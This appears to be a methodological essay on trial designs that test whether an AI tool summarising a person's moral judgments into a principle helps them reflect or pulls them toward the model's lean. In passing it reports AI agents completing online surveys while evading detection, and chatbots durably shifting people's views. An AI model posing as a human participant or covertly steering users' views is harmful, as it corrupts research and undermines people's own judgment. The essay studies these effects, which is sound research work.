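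A difference between people who reflect with a model and people who reflect alone doesn't prove that the model's lean influenced anyone. Suppose people who think alone become surer of their first reactions, while people who read a principle from the model stay as unsure as they were. The principle may only have kept them from growing surer of their first reactions, which nobody would call reflection. Similarly, if both groups reach the same judgments, that doesn't prove the model improved anyone's thinking. The order of the cases may have shaped the judgments in both groups, in which case the model did no worse than a flawed alternative.

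A good reply is that the comparison estimates what the model adds to what would have happened without it, so the unaided group only has to be realistic, not neutral, just as the control group in a drug trial doesn't have to be healthy. If the real alternative to the tool is ten minutes of ordinary thinking, with all its faults, then that is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to use the tool.

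The reply holds for the size of the difference but leaves open whether the difference is good. To judge that, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from either group, and they can use known biases. For example, they can randomise the order of the cases and measure how much each group's final judgments still depend on it. Suppose judgments of a case initially differ by 20 percentage points between the two orders. If the gap is still 20 points after people think alone but 8 points after they read a principle, the principle has reduced an order effect that almost nobody would defend.

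Even this test can mislead, because a person who applies any rule mechanically stops being sensitive to order. The model may also make the bias permanent. It writes Ana's principle from her first judgments, so if the order of the cases shaped those judgments, it may also shape the principle she comes to regard as her considered view. Researchers can check whether people who saw the cases in different orders receive systematically different principles.

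### When the unaided group uses AI anyway

These comparisons assume that people in the unaided groups don't use AI. Many such trials recruit through online platforms, where nobody is watching and participants might ask a chatbot to write a moral principle for them.

The best evidence on how often participants use AI in online studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it to help with a study at least once. But they had done so in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those cases. The 1% figure may be too low, because 76.5% of the 408 also used other AI services, whose records the researchers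 didn't have.

The average covers every kind of study, and participants would be more tempted to use AI in Ana's than in most. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer tasks. Over half of the AI-assisted submissions involved attitudes, preferences or other personal answers, so people also use chatbots for questions that have no correct answer.

Studies that ask people to write have found higher rates. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably hadn't written themselves. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but a difference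 that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

If secret users end up as consistent as the people who read the model's principle, the gap between the groups shrinks in proportion:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − share of the unaided group that uses AI)

In the invented results, people who wrote their own principle judged 7.9 pairs alike and people who read the model's judged 9.0 alike, a gap of 1.1. If 8% of the people writing their own principle secretly used a model, the gap would shrink only slightly, to about 1.0. If 83.7% did, it would shrink to about 0.2, and the researchers might conclude that people do nearly as well alone. Secret use also hides pull toward the model. Widely used models have similar leanings, so people who consult any of them will probably shift the same way as the group that reads the model's principle.

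The group that reads a principle written by a person also has a weakness, because the writers may use AI. Condensing 20 judgments into one sentence is a kind of summary, and Xu and Malkin cite an estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. Having the writers work in the same room as the researchers would avoid this problem.

Some participants might be AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that these agents can complete surveys and evade current detection methods, and concluded that coherent answers no longer show that a human gave them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members. One of them works for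 Prolific and another used to advise it. A study funded by Prolific, reported in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

AI agents posing as participants are probably a small problem on a good platform, but they make it risky to judge data by its coherence. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that online researchers have long treated careful, coherent answers as good data. In a trial where coherence is the outcome, excluding people who contradict themselves would remove the participants the tool is meant to help and keep the agents.

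### Detecting and discouraging AI use

The software can record what people paste. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and anyone who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions. Asher and colleagues also looked for answers with too few keystrokes for their length. In the group that writes principles, researchers can also check how similar the principles are to each other, because the suspected AI answers in Xu and Malkin's survey were more alike than the human answers.

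None of these methods detects someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and clicks the matching verdict. This is a serious gap for Ana's trial, where participants respond mostly by clicking. More than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers.

Asking participants afterwards whether they used AI doesn't help much. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied it, including the few whose pasting suggested otherwise. Asking them beforehand not to use AI may work better. The researchers flagged none of the 50 people who received this request and four of the 50 who didn't, though a difference that small could be chance. When they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell, but they still estimated it at 27.5% or more, and 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply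 to an open question. People also risk little by ignoring a ban. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that explicitly prohibited AI and where a payment decision had been made, and all 60 were paid.

A supervised session is the safest option. Benjamin and colleagues brought students into a laboratory partly to monitor them, but this meant that their sample was mostly between 18 and 22. If the trial has to run online, every group needs the same monitoring and the same amount of writing. Otherwise the software will catch AI use only in the groups that type. As with participants who see through the blinding, the main analysis should keep the people the software flags, and a second analysis can leave them out to show how much they affect the result.

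Even participants who follow every instruction may have been influenced by a model before the experiment. About 63% of the 2,500 Prolific workers that Sehgal and colleagues surveyed said they used ChatGPT at least weekly, and some of them have presumably discussed moral questions with it. Researchers can ask about this use before the trial and check whether frequent users' unaided judgments are already closer to the model's typical answers, although frequent users may also differ from other participants in other ways.

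## What a delayed retest can and cannot show

Most of these comparisons could be done in one afternoon, while Ana still remembers the principle and the researchers are still waiting for her answers. The researchers could then invite her back a week or two later to see whether her changes have lasted. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots that measured beliefs only right after each conversation, describes a follow-up as the way to tell lasting revision from passing compliance. A follow-up can do that, but it can't show whether the AI helped Ana reflect or influenced her views, because the effects of both can last.

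### Three questions for the second visit

Researchers can ask whether Ana gives the same verdicts again, whether she still accepts the principle, and whether she applies it to new cases when nobody mentions it. She may repeat every revised verdict from memory but have forgotten the principle. Or she may say that years of life should decide, then judge new patients as the control group does. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with lotteries, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

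Fresh cases give the best evidence that the principle has changed how the participant judges, but only if she hasn't just been reminded of it. The session should therefore start with fresh cases, then move to the old ones, and mention principles only at the end. Questions about her reasons should also come at the end, because giving reasons can change an answer. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them why.

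Researchers can test whether Ana still accepts the principle by having her rate it among several unlabeled rules, including another that fitted her first answers equally well. If she agrees with all of them, her agreement with the principle is weak evidence that she still accepts it.

### How many answers change without any treatment

Suppose Ana has a settled verdict on every case but gives the wrong answer with probability e, because she misreads something or clicks on the wrong patient. If her slips are independent, her answers on two occasions differ when she slips on one of them but not the other:

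chance that two answers differ = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

With e at 0.08, the chance of a changed answer is about 0.15, or an average of 3 changes in 20 cases. Ana changed four answers, but a person with this error rate who saw no principle and reconsidered nothing would change four or more about a third of the time.

An error rate of 8% is realistic. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judge them again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of people moved from one side of the seven-point scale to the other, which corresponds to an e of just under 0.08. The share who switched sides ranged from 8% for one dilemma (95% interval 5% to 11%) to 20% for another (16% to 26%). About another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, which isn't an option in Ana's cases.

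Few of these changes seem to have come from reflection. When 241 of the participants returned for a third session, those who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed any of their judgments, and these people accounted for about 19% of the reversals.

The kidney cases in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* are closer to Ana's. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of them in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed answers from 52 people in the larger of their two studies. For each person and case, they calculated how often the person gave their most common answer. In the three cases that nearly everyone judged alike, the average was at least 99%. In the three that divided people, it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%, each with a margin of error of about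 4 percentage points.

These figures show how often people departed from their usual answer, not how often their answers changed between two sessions. If everyone departed from their usual answer 13% of the time, the same person's answers in two sessions would differ about 23% of the time. But some people never departed from it and others split almost evenly, which lowers the rate to just under 20%. In a set of 20 divisive cases, that is nearly four changes, about as many as Ana made. Researchers who choose divisive cases so that a stranger's principle will fit poorly should therefore expect more noise.

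Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched 79.6% of the time for two models of the same person and 73.4% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from the method, because the predictions would have matched only 88.6% of the time even for an imaginary person who followed a fixed set of rules perfectly. Even so, people resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled each other.

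Ana changed four answers within an hour, while she could still remember her first ones, so the changes are less likely to be noise than if she had answered two weeks apart. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, the control group's opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.94. For Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's dilemmas, answers given a week apart had an average correlation of 0.66. The questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

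People's agreement with moral principles also varies over time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies that repeated a questionnaire containing general moral statements. The correlations between test and retest for its five scales ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the other. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), Rehren compared responses to dilemmas with responses to two such questionnaires and found them similarly stable. If Ana rejects her principle after two weeks, the change may just be this ordinary variation.

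### How noise can look like correction

Dora, another invented participant, has always favoured the patient with the most years to lose, but she slips in 8% of cases. She never sees a principle. In 20 cases, she breaks her own rule 1.6 times on average. On the retest, she gets 92% of those cases right and slips in 8% of the cases she got right before. That makes about 1.5 changes in each direction, so on average 18.4 of her 20 answers still fit her rule.

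A researcher who looked only at the judgments that broke the rule would find that Dora corrected 92% of them without help. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of results that were unusual partly by chance to be followed by more ordinary ones. Ana's tool encourages the mistake of looking only at these judgments because it directs attention to them.

Choosing people by their scores has the same effect. Among people like Dora, about 7 in 100 will break the rule at least four times in the first session. If a trial recruits only these people because they seem to need the most help, their average fit will rise from 16 or less to 18.4 even without treatment.

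Regression to the mean also weakens one argument that the principle caused Ana's changes. The argument relies on the 0.3% chance that four random changes would all fall among the six judgments that didn't fit, but that figure is correct only if every answer is equally likely to flip. If the six were close calls, each with a 50% chance of flipping, and the other 14 each had a 4% chance, then about half of the people who flipped exactly four answers would flip only answers that didn't fit.

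A third session doesn't solve the problem. If Dora's first two answers to a case differ, one of them was a slip, and her third answer will match her second answer half the time on average. But when she changed toward her rule, the first answer was the slip, and she will repeat the corrected answer 92% of the time because she held the rule all along.

Chance can also make a principle look worse at the retest. When a model picks the rule that best fits a person's answers from many candidates, some of that fit comes from slips that happen to match the rule. Those slips mostly won't recur, so the fit will tend to fall. A control group is subject to all of these effects too, so comparing the groups removes them on average.

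The control group's judgements may also become more orderly on their own. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues analysed 404 people who judged kidney cases in three to five sessions, and divided them into four groups by how stable their judgements were. In two of the groups, 196 people in total, decisions came to depend on fewer features over time. Keswani and colleagues say that these people may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and that their choices alone can't show which.

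### Lasting change after false feedback and persuasion

A change in someone's views can last even when a trick caused it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) extended earlier choice-blindness experiments by asking people for their views again. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of those answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of these reversals and accepted the rest as their own.

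Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later, before learning of the trick. There were 140 people in the first experiment and 232 in the second. The table shows how many ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer:

| Original answer | Minutes later, first experiment | Minutes later, second experiment | A week later, first experiment | A week later, second experiment |
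|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and the person accepted it | 73% | 67% | 41% | 47% |
| Reversed, and the person corrected it | 10% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Left alone | 11% | 13% | 12% | 17% |

People who accepted a reversal had been less confident in their original answer, so they might have changed more anyway. Comparing all the reversed answers with all those left alone is fairer, because the software chose at random which answers to reverse. Within minutes, the reversed answers had moved about 12 to 13 points further on the 100-point scale than the others, though nobody had given these people any reason to change. A week later, the difference had shrunk to about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

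Half the participants had to give their own reasons for each answer they went over, and the others only had to read it aloud. A week later, reversed answers that participants had accepted as their own had shifted their ratings by about 20 points if they had explained those answers, and by about 10 if they had only read them aloud. Similarly, if Ana writes a paragraph defending her principle, she may keep it longer, whether or not she held it to begin with.

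AI persuasion can last even longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to "very effectively persuade" them otherwise, then answered their points over three rounds. In the first study, belief on a 100-point scale fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that chatted about something else. The researchers found no significant change in the effect after ten days or two months.

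Many people would call this help, since the model offered evidence against claims that are often quite implausible, but few would say the same of the tablet trick. Both changes were still there at the retest, so persistence doesn't distinguish them. How much a change fades isn't a reliable guide either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 36% to 42% of the effect of political conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, although those conversations also offered arguments.

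The effects of an AI dialogue intended to help people reflect can also last. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that such a dialogue raised people's intellectual humility by about 0.41 standard deviations compared with a control group. The measured gain was just as large 14 days later, though the margin of error is wide enough that up to about half of it could have been lost.

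The experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows why a lasting change need not be the person's own. It randomly assigned people to discuss dilemmas with one of two opposed models. Right afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, and much of both gaps remained two weeks later. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments instead of just complying, and they may be right. But chance determined which arguments each person internalised. If lasting two weeks were enough to make a view someone's own, the same person could have ended up with either of two opposed moral outlooks as their own, depending on which model they were assigned.

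### What the delay rules out

Two weeks later, the principle is no longer on the screen, and any mood that made it attractive has probably passed. If Ana still applies it to new patients without a reminder, she wasn't just being polite or following the last thing she read. Some effects fade much sooner. The shift toward personal values that Rahman and colleagues found after chatbot conversations had nearly disappeared once people had done another task.

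The delay removes less of the pressure participants feel to please if the second session looks like a continuation of the first. An invitation that doesn't mention the AI tool would help the sessions seem separate.

A change that came from reflection can also fade. Ana may have understood a good point and then forgotten it. If the principle helped only by making her notice that she had misread two ages, she may misread them again when she sees the cases again. To know whether the principle helped at the time, researchers also need the results from the first session.

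### Remembered answers, dropout and the choice of interval

If Ana remembers that she chose the younger patient in case 12, she can choose that patient again without rethinking the case. To make old answers harder to recall, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the names of the people in their dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues randomly swapped the two patients' positions on the screen and reordered their features. Researchers could also write a twin for each old case, with slightly different numbers but the same considerations on each side. If people follow the principle in 17 of the old cases but only 14 of the twins, they may be remembering about three of those 17 verdicts.

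Influence may also last through memory. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people infer their attitudes partly from what they believe they said before. Ana could forget every verdict and still remember being told that she bases her decisions on years of life, so disguising the cases wouldn't remove this effect. Only a comparison with people who received a different description could reveal it.

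Participants drop out of long studies. In Keswani and colleagues' study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three sessions and 132 completed all five. People who disliked their principle may be less willing to return, which would make the principle seem more durable than it was.

Costello and colleagues checked for this by assuming that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original beliefs. The estimated effect was still 12.7 points. For Ana's trial, suppose 80% of each group returns and the principle still adds an average of two judgments among them. If it has no remaining effect on those who don't return, the average effect across everyone is 2 × 0.8, or 1.6 judgments.

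When researchers want to show that a benefit lasts, it is cautious to assume that people who missed the retest went back to their first answers. But when they want to show that a tool is harmless and are measuring pull toward the model, that assumption makes the model look safer. The cautious assumption is then that the missing people moved at least as far toward the model as those who took the retest.

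A longer interval gives people more time to forget their answers, but also more time to drop out, read the news or discuss the cases with a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues chose two weeks, which they considered long enough to reduce memory of earlier answers and still capture lasting effects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong left about a week between their three sessions and paid a bonus to people who completed them all. Of the 288 people they invited to the last session, 262 completed it on time.

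Two weeks seems reasonable for a first retest, with another at two months to see whether the effect is fading. But each retest also gives participants practice and may push them toward simpler rules. If a random half of participants skip the two-week session, researchers can see whether attending it changed the results at two months.

### A counterargument before the retest

An ordinary retest shows what people do when nobody challenges their view. Researchers could make the test harder by giving participants a good argument against the principle a few days before they return. Ana, for example, might read that a rule about years of life lets newly arrived young patients repeatedly overtake an older one, who may wait for years and never get treated.

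Keeping the principle after reading this isn't enough to pass, since a stubborn person would keep it too. Dropping it isn't necessarily a failure either, because the argument is a good one. What matters is whether people respond to the quality of the argument. Researchers can randomly assign them a sound argument, an equally long one whose conclusion doesn't follow, or none. Here are invented results for three groups, showing how many of 20 fresh cases people judge in line with the principle they read:

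| Group | No argument | Flawed argument | Sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 15.5 | 13 |
| B | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| C | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In an ordinary retest, the three groups would look the same. If the retest includes the arguments, people in group A give up the rule in three cases when given a sound reason, but hardly at all when given a bad one. Group B gives way to either argument, as they may have given way to the principle when they first read it. Group C doesn't respond to criticism.

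The argument about waiting should mostly change verdicts in cases where one patient has waited much longer. If people change just as many verdicts when both patients have waited equally long, they have probably become less sure of the rule in general and aren't applying the argument.

The counterargument should be a short, fixed text written by a person and checked by outside raters, which is a fairer challenge than a chatbot's reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI that argued for it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over coached elite debaters was 4.1 points, but it disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed. A long AI reply would therefore partly test how well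 Ana handles a large amount of information at once.

Even group A's results don't show where people's views came from. Someone who adopted a model's view along with good reasons for it could respond to both arguments just as sensibly. To investigate this, researchers can run the test with two models that lean in opposite directions and give each model's readers the best short case for the other model's rule. Suppose the two groups' final positions differ by 6 percentage points without these arguments. If the arguments shrink the gap to 2 points, most of it depended on people having read only one side. If the gap stays at 6, the groups may hold different views that both withstand criticism, or they may have stopped considering new arguments. Their responses to a flawed argument can help show which.

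## A trial that combines the controls

Each of these controls tests one explanation for Ana's four changes and leaves others open. Researchers could run a separate experiment for each control, but the participants, cases and scoring would differ between experiments, so subtracting one result from another would make little sense. A single trial with five groups avoids this problem.

### Five groups and three sessions

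| Group | What people do for ten minutes in the second session | What the group accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Retest only | An unrelated task | Noise and practice |
| Unaided reflection | Think about their 20 cases and write a few sentences about them | Time to think |
| Mismatched principle | Read a principle drawn from someone else's judgments and check it against their cases | Reading a plausible rule |
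| Own principle, model A | Read the principle that model A wrote from their judgments and check it | A rule that fits, with A's lean |
| Own principle, model B | Read the principle that model B wrote from their judgments and check it | A rule that fits, with B's lean |

In the first session, everyone judges the 20 cases, rates their confidence in each verdict, and ticks the features that should never matter. They then judge ten pairs of cases, with the cases in each pair differing only in those features. That makes 40 verdicts, which seems manageable, since the nine people in the car study by Blair and colleagues labelled 50 scenarios in about 12 minutes on average. Before the next session, both models write a principle for every participant, and the researchers measure both models' leans.

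The second session follows a week later. The software assigns people to groups only when they log in for it, so anyone who quits after the first session can't unbalance the groups. Lyu and colleagues also waited until the second session to assign groups. Every group spends exactly ten minutes on its task, so extra time can't explain a difference between groups. It could in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where people who talked with a chatbot took about 3.7 minutes longer than those who only read. Everyone then judges the original 20 cases again, followed by ten pairs of new cases.

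Two weeks later, a third session starts with ten more new pairs and then returns to the old cases. It ends with questions about the principle, who wrote it and what the study was for, followed by the debriefing.

The trial therefore needs three sets of pairs, and one set may be easier than another. Rahman and colleagues had the same problem with their values questionnaire, which they split into three parallel forms and tested on 100 people beforehand. Average scores on the forms still differed by up to 0.37 points on a six-point scale, so they rotated the order in which participants received them. Rotating the sets of pairs would address the problem in Ana's trial too. The trial also gives each person a starting score, so the researchers can measure any rise in consistency as well as its final level.

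The three groups that read a principle see it in the same fixed form, under the same sentence: "A language model wrote this principle after reading answers to these cases." Nobody learns which model wrote it. Half of the mismatched principles come from model A and half from model B, and none fits more than 10 of the reader's 20 judgments. The analysts know the groups only by code letters until they finish the main analysis.

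### What to settle in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish a plan that names two main outcomes, both measured on the fresh cases in the second session. One is the rise in matched-pair consistency. The other is final position, the share of cases in which a person favours the younger patient. Retention, pull toward the model and the delayed results are secondary. If the plan contains a mistake, the researchers can report a change to it, and readers can judge that change against the public original. Lyu and colleagues, for example, preregistered an analysis meant for data with several levels, found that their data had only one, and reported the change.

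Five groups allow ten comparisons between pairs of groups. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The real figure is lower because the comparisons share groups, but it is still too high. Researchers don't agree on how to handle this. Lee, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials*, reviewed 97 British health trials with three or more groups. Of the 90 that analysed whether a treatment worked, only 37% corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of those used either the Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% among the comparisons, or *hierarchical testing*, which takes the comparisons in a fixed order and stops at the first result that isn't statistically significant.

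Hierarchical testing suits this trial because the comparisons have a natural order. The researchers combine the two groups that read their own principle and compare them first with the retest-only group, then with the unaided-reflection group, and then with the mismatched-principle group. Each test can use the full 5% significance level because the researchers stop testing at the first result that isn't significant.

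The comparison between A's readers and B's readers should stay outside this sequence. It is a test for harm, so a stricter threshold would make it easier for a model with a strong lean to pass. A stricter threshold normally guards against claiming a benefit that isn't there.

The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, has separate extensions for trials with several groups and for trials that aim to show equivalence. This trial would need both. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers following the multi-group extension should report every planned comparison and say whether they corrected for multiple tests.

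### The same gains in two different trials

Suppose 393 people finish in each group. Model A favours the younger patient in 80% of cases and model B in 20%, so their leans differ by 60 points. Two ordinary models may never differ that much, in which case A and B can be two versions of the tool that choose differently among principles that fit equally well. All the results below are invented. The two versions of the trial have the same gains in consistency, and only the final positions differ:

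| Group | Rise in matched-pair consistency | Final position, first version | Final position, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest only | 1 point | 50% | 50% |
| Unaided reflection | 4 points | 50% | 50% |
| Mismatched principle | 5 points | 50% | 50% |
| Own principle, model A | 9 points | 50.5% | 56% |
| Own principle, model B | 9 points | 49.5% | 44% |

Scores are 8 points higher with people's own principles than with a retest, 5 points higher than with unaided reflection and 4 points higher than with a mismatched principle. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each difference has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so none is likely to be due to chance.

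The 9 points can be divided only tentatively into 1 for practice, 3 for thinking, 1 for reading any rule and 4 for reading a rule that fits. The estimate of 4 points is fairly secure, because the groups it compares did the same things with different principles. The estimate of 1 point for reading any rule is not secure, because the difference between the mismatched and unaided groups has a margin of error of 2.8 points, and people checking a stranger's rule had less time for their own thoughts.

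The two versions are identical up to this point, so a researcher who measured only consistency would report the same success in both. They differ in readers' final positions. The share of the difference between the models that passes through to their readers (the coefficient c from the regression) is 1 ÷ 60, or about 0.02, in the first version and 12 ÷ 60, or 0.20, in the second.

Consistency scores can't show this because they measure how steadily people judge, regardless of which way they lean. Retention might not show it either, because it doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Suppose everyone who reads their own principle keeps 16 of the original 20 judgments and changes four. In the first version, A's readers make about two changes toward the younger patient and two toward the older one. In the second, they make about 2.6 toward the younger and 1.4 toward the older, while B's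 readers do the reverse.

The first version supports the claim that the principles helped people put their own views in order. People who read principles from two models with very different leanings reached nearly the same verdicts, and they gained more than people who read principles that didn't fit them. In the second version, principles that fit the participants still did better than strangers' principles, so the participants' own judgments mattered. But the model the software picked for them also affected which patient they would treat. Over 20 cases, the choice of model changed an average of 2.4 verdicts per person. If a hospital used the tool to learn what its staff think, the results would partly reflect the model it had bought.

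### Showing that influence is small

The gap in the first version is 1 point, and even a gap of zero wouldn't rule out some influence. A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the trial was too small. People often forget this. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found that 108 articles in one psychology journal contained the words "no effect", and that almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Rahman and colleagues were more careful. They reported that the largest gap between their three chatbots was 0.145 points and, next to it, that they could reliably detect only gaps of 0.372 or more. The chatbots' effects were only 0.31 to 0.43 points, so one chatbot could have had a considerably larger effect than another without the study detecting it.

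An *equivalence test* reverses the usual burden of proof. The researchers first choose the smallest gap that would matter, then test separately whether the true gap is below that limit in each direction. If it passes both tests, they can say that any influence is smaller than the limit. They can do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval around the estimated gap and checking that all of it lies inside the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on one side.

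One of Lakens's examples also concerns moral judgment. An early experiment with about 21 people per group had found that seeing organic food made people judge others much more harshly. A replication with 184 people found average ratings of 5.25 without organic food and 5.22 with it on a seven-point scale. The replication ruled out effects as large as 0.384 points in either direction, a limit based on what the first study could have detected. That is more informative than finding no significant difference.

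For Ana's trial, suppose the researchers decide beforehand that the most influence they would tolerate is a share of 0.05. With leans 60 points apart, that is a gap of 3 points, or 0.6 verdicts in 20. As in the earlier example, final positions have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.8 with initial positions. With 393 people per group, the 90% interval around the 1-point gap runs from about −0.1 to 2.1. The first version passes because the whole interval is within 3 points of zero. With 50 people per group, the interval around the same gap would run from −2.0 to 4.0, so the trial could neither detect influence nor rule out a gap above 3 points.

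A gap can also be real but smaller than the limit. With 2,000 people per group, the 95% interval around a 1-point gap would run from about 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the researchers would know that the model's lean has an effect and that the effect is below their limit.

Researchers need to justify the limit they choose. When no theory does so, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that they have the resources to study, which is about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people per group. That may be acceptable for an exploratory experiment, but it is a bad rule for a safety claim because it allows more influence in smaller trials. Here, 0.41 standard deviations is about 6 points, so a company with a small budget could declare its tool harmless even if a tenth of the difference between the models passed to users. It would be better to base the limit on how many verdicts a hospital would let depend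 on its choice of supplier.

An equivalence test is also uninformative if the models hardly differ. If their leans were 70% and 68%, people could adopt their model's position completely and the gap between the groups would still be only 2 points, within the limit of 3.

Researchers can reverse the test to show that influence is large enough to matter. In the second version, the 95% interval around the 12-point gap runs from 10.7 to 13.3, which is entirely above 3 points. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes how to plan both kinds of test by simulation, which helps when a design is too complicated for a standard formula.

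### What each pattern of results supports

In this table, "better" means that people's own principles raised consistency more than the comparison did. "Same" and "small" mean that the result passed an equivalence test, and "large" means that the gap was clearly above the limit.

| Own principle against unaided reflection | Own principle against mismatched principle | Gap between A's and B's readers | Conclusion |
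|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Small | Reflective aid, with little influence from the models' leans |
| Better | Better | Large | Aid and influence together |
| Better | Better | Too uncertain to call | Aid, with the question of influence still open |
| Better | Same | Small | Reading a definite rule helps, and it need not be one's own |
| Better | Same | Large | People become consistent by following whatever rule they read |
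| Same | Better | Small | A fitting rule does as well as thinking alone, and a stranger's rule does worse |
| Same | Same | Small | The tool adds nothing to ten minutes of thought |
| Same | Same | Large | Influence without a gain in consistency |

Even if A's and B's readers finish close together, both models could have moved them in the same direction, so researchers should also compare them with the unaided group. In the first version, A's readers finish at 50.5% and B's at 49.5%, close to the unaided group's 50%, so there is no sign of a shared influence on how people weigh age.

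The row with aid and influence together is probably the most common result. Aid and influence may affect different cases, and the confidence ratings can show whether the 12-point gap comes mostly from cases people were unsure about.

The gain in consistency and the gap between models may also affect different people. Suppose 60% of participants would have received the same principle from either model. Apart from chance, the 12-point gap comes from the other 40%, among whom it is 30 points. If consistency rose by 9 points in both sets of people, the tool helped most users without the choice of model affecting them, but that choice heavily affected the rest.

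A later measurement can also separate the two effects. Suppose that after two weeks the gap has shrunk from 12 points to 2, but people are still 8 points more consistent than at the start. They have kept most of the benefit and lost most of the lean they picked up from the model. It would be much worse if consistency had fallen back to the retest group's level while the gap stayed at 12 points.

### How many people the trial needs

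*Power* is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two groups with a 5% threshold, the approximate formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so d is 0.2 for the 4-point advantage over a mismatched principle. The formula gives 392, and the more exact table in Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) gives 393.

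| Aim, with 80% power | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 0.2 between two groups | 393 | 786 |
| The same, with a 1% threshold | 586 | 1,172 |
| The same, adjusting for a starting score correlated 0.5 with the outcome | 295 | 590 |
| Show that a difference is smaller than 0.2 | 429 | 858 |
| Show that a difference is smaller than 0.1 | 1,713 | 3,426 |
| Detect a difference of differences of 0.2, in four groups | 785 | 3,140 |
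| Detect a difference of differences of 0.1, in four groups | 3,140 | 12,560 |

The sample sizes for showing that a difference is small come from Lakens and assume the true difference is zero. If it isn't, the trial needs more people.

An effect of 0.2 is a cautious guess. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, talking with a neutral chatbot raised the quality of a later group discussion by 0.27 standard deviations compared with written reflection, and by 0.31 compared with an unrelated video. The 1,173 participants talked in groups of three and the main outcome was measured per group, so each condition had only about 130 data points. The trial was planned to have over 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.3. A simple comparison of two conditions would have needed more data for that, since MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*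 lists 175 per condition for an effect of 0.3.

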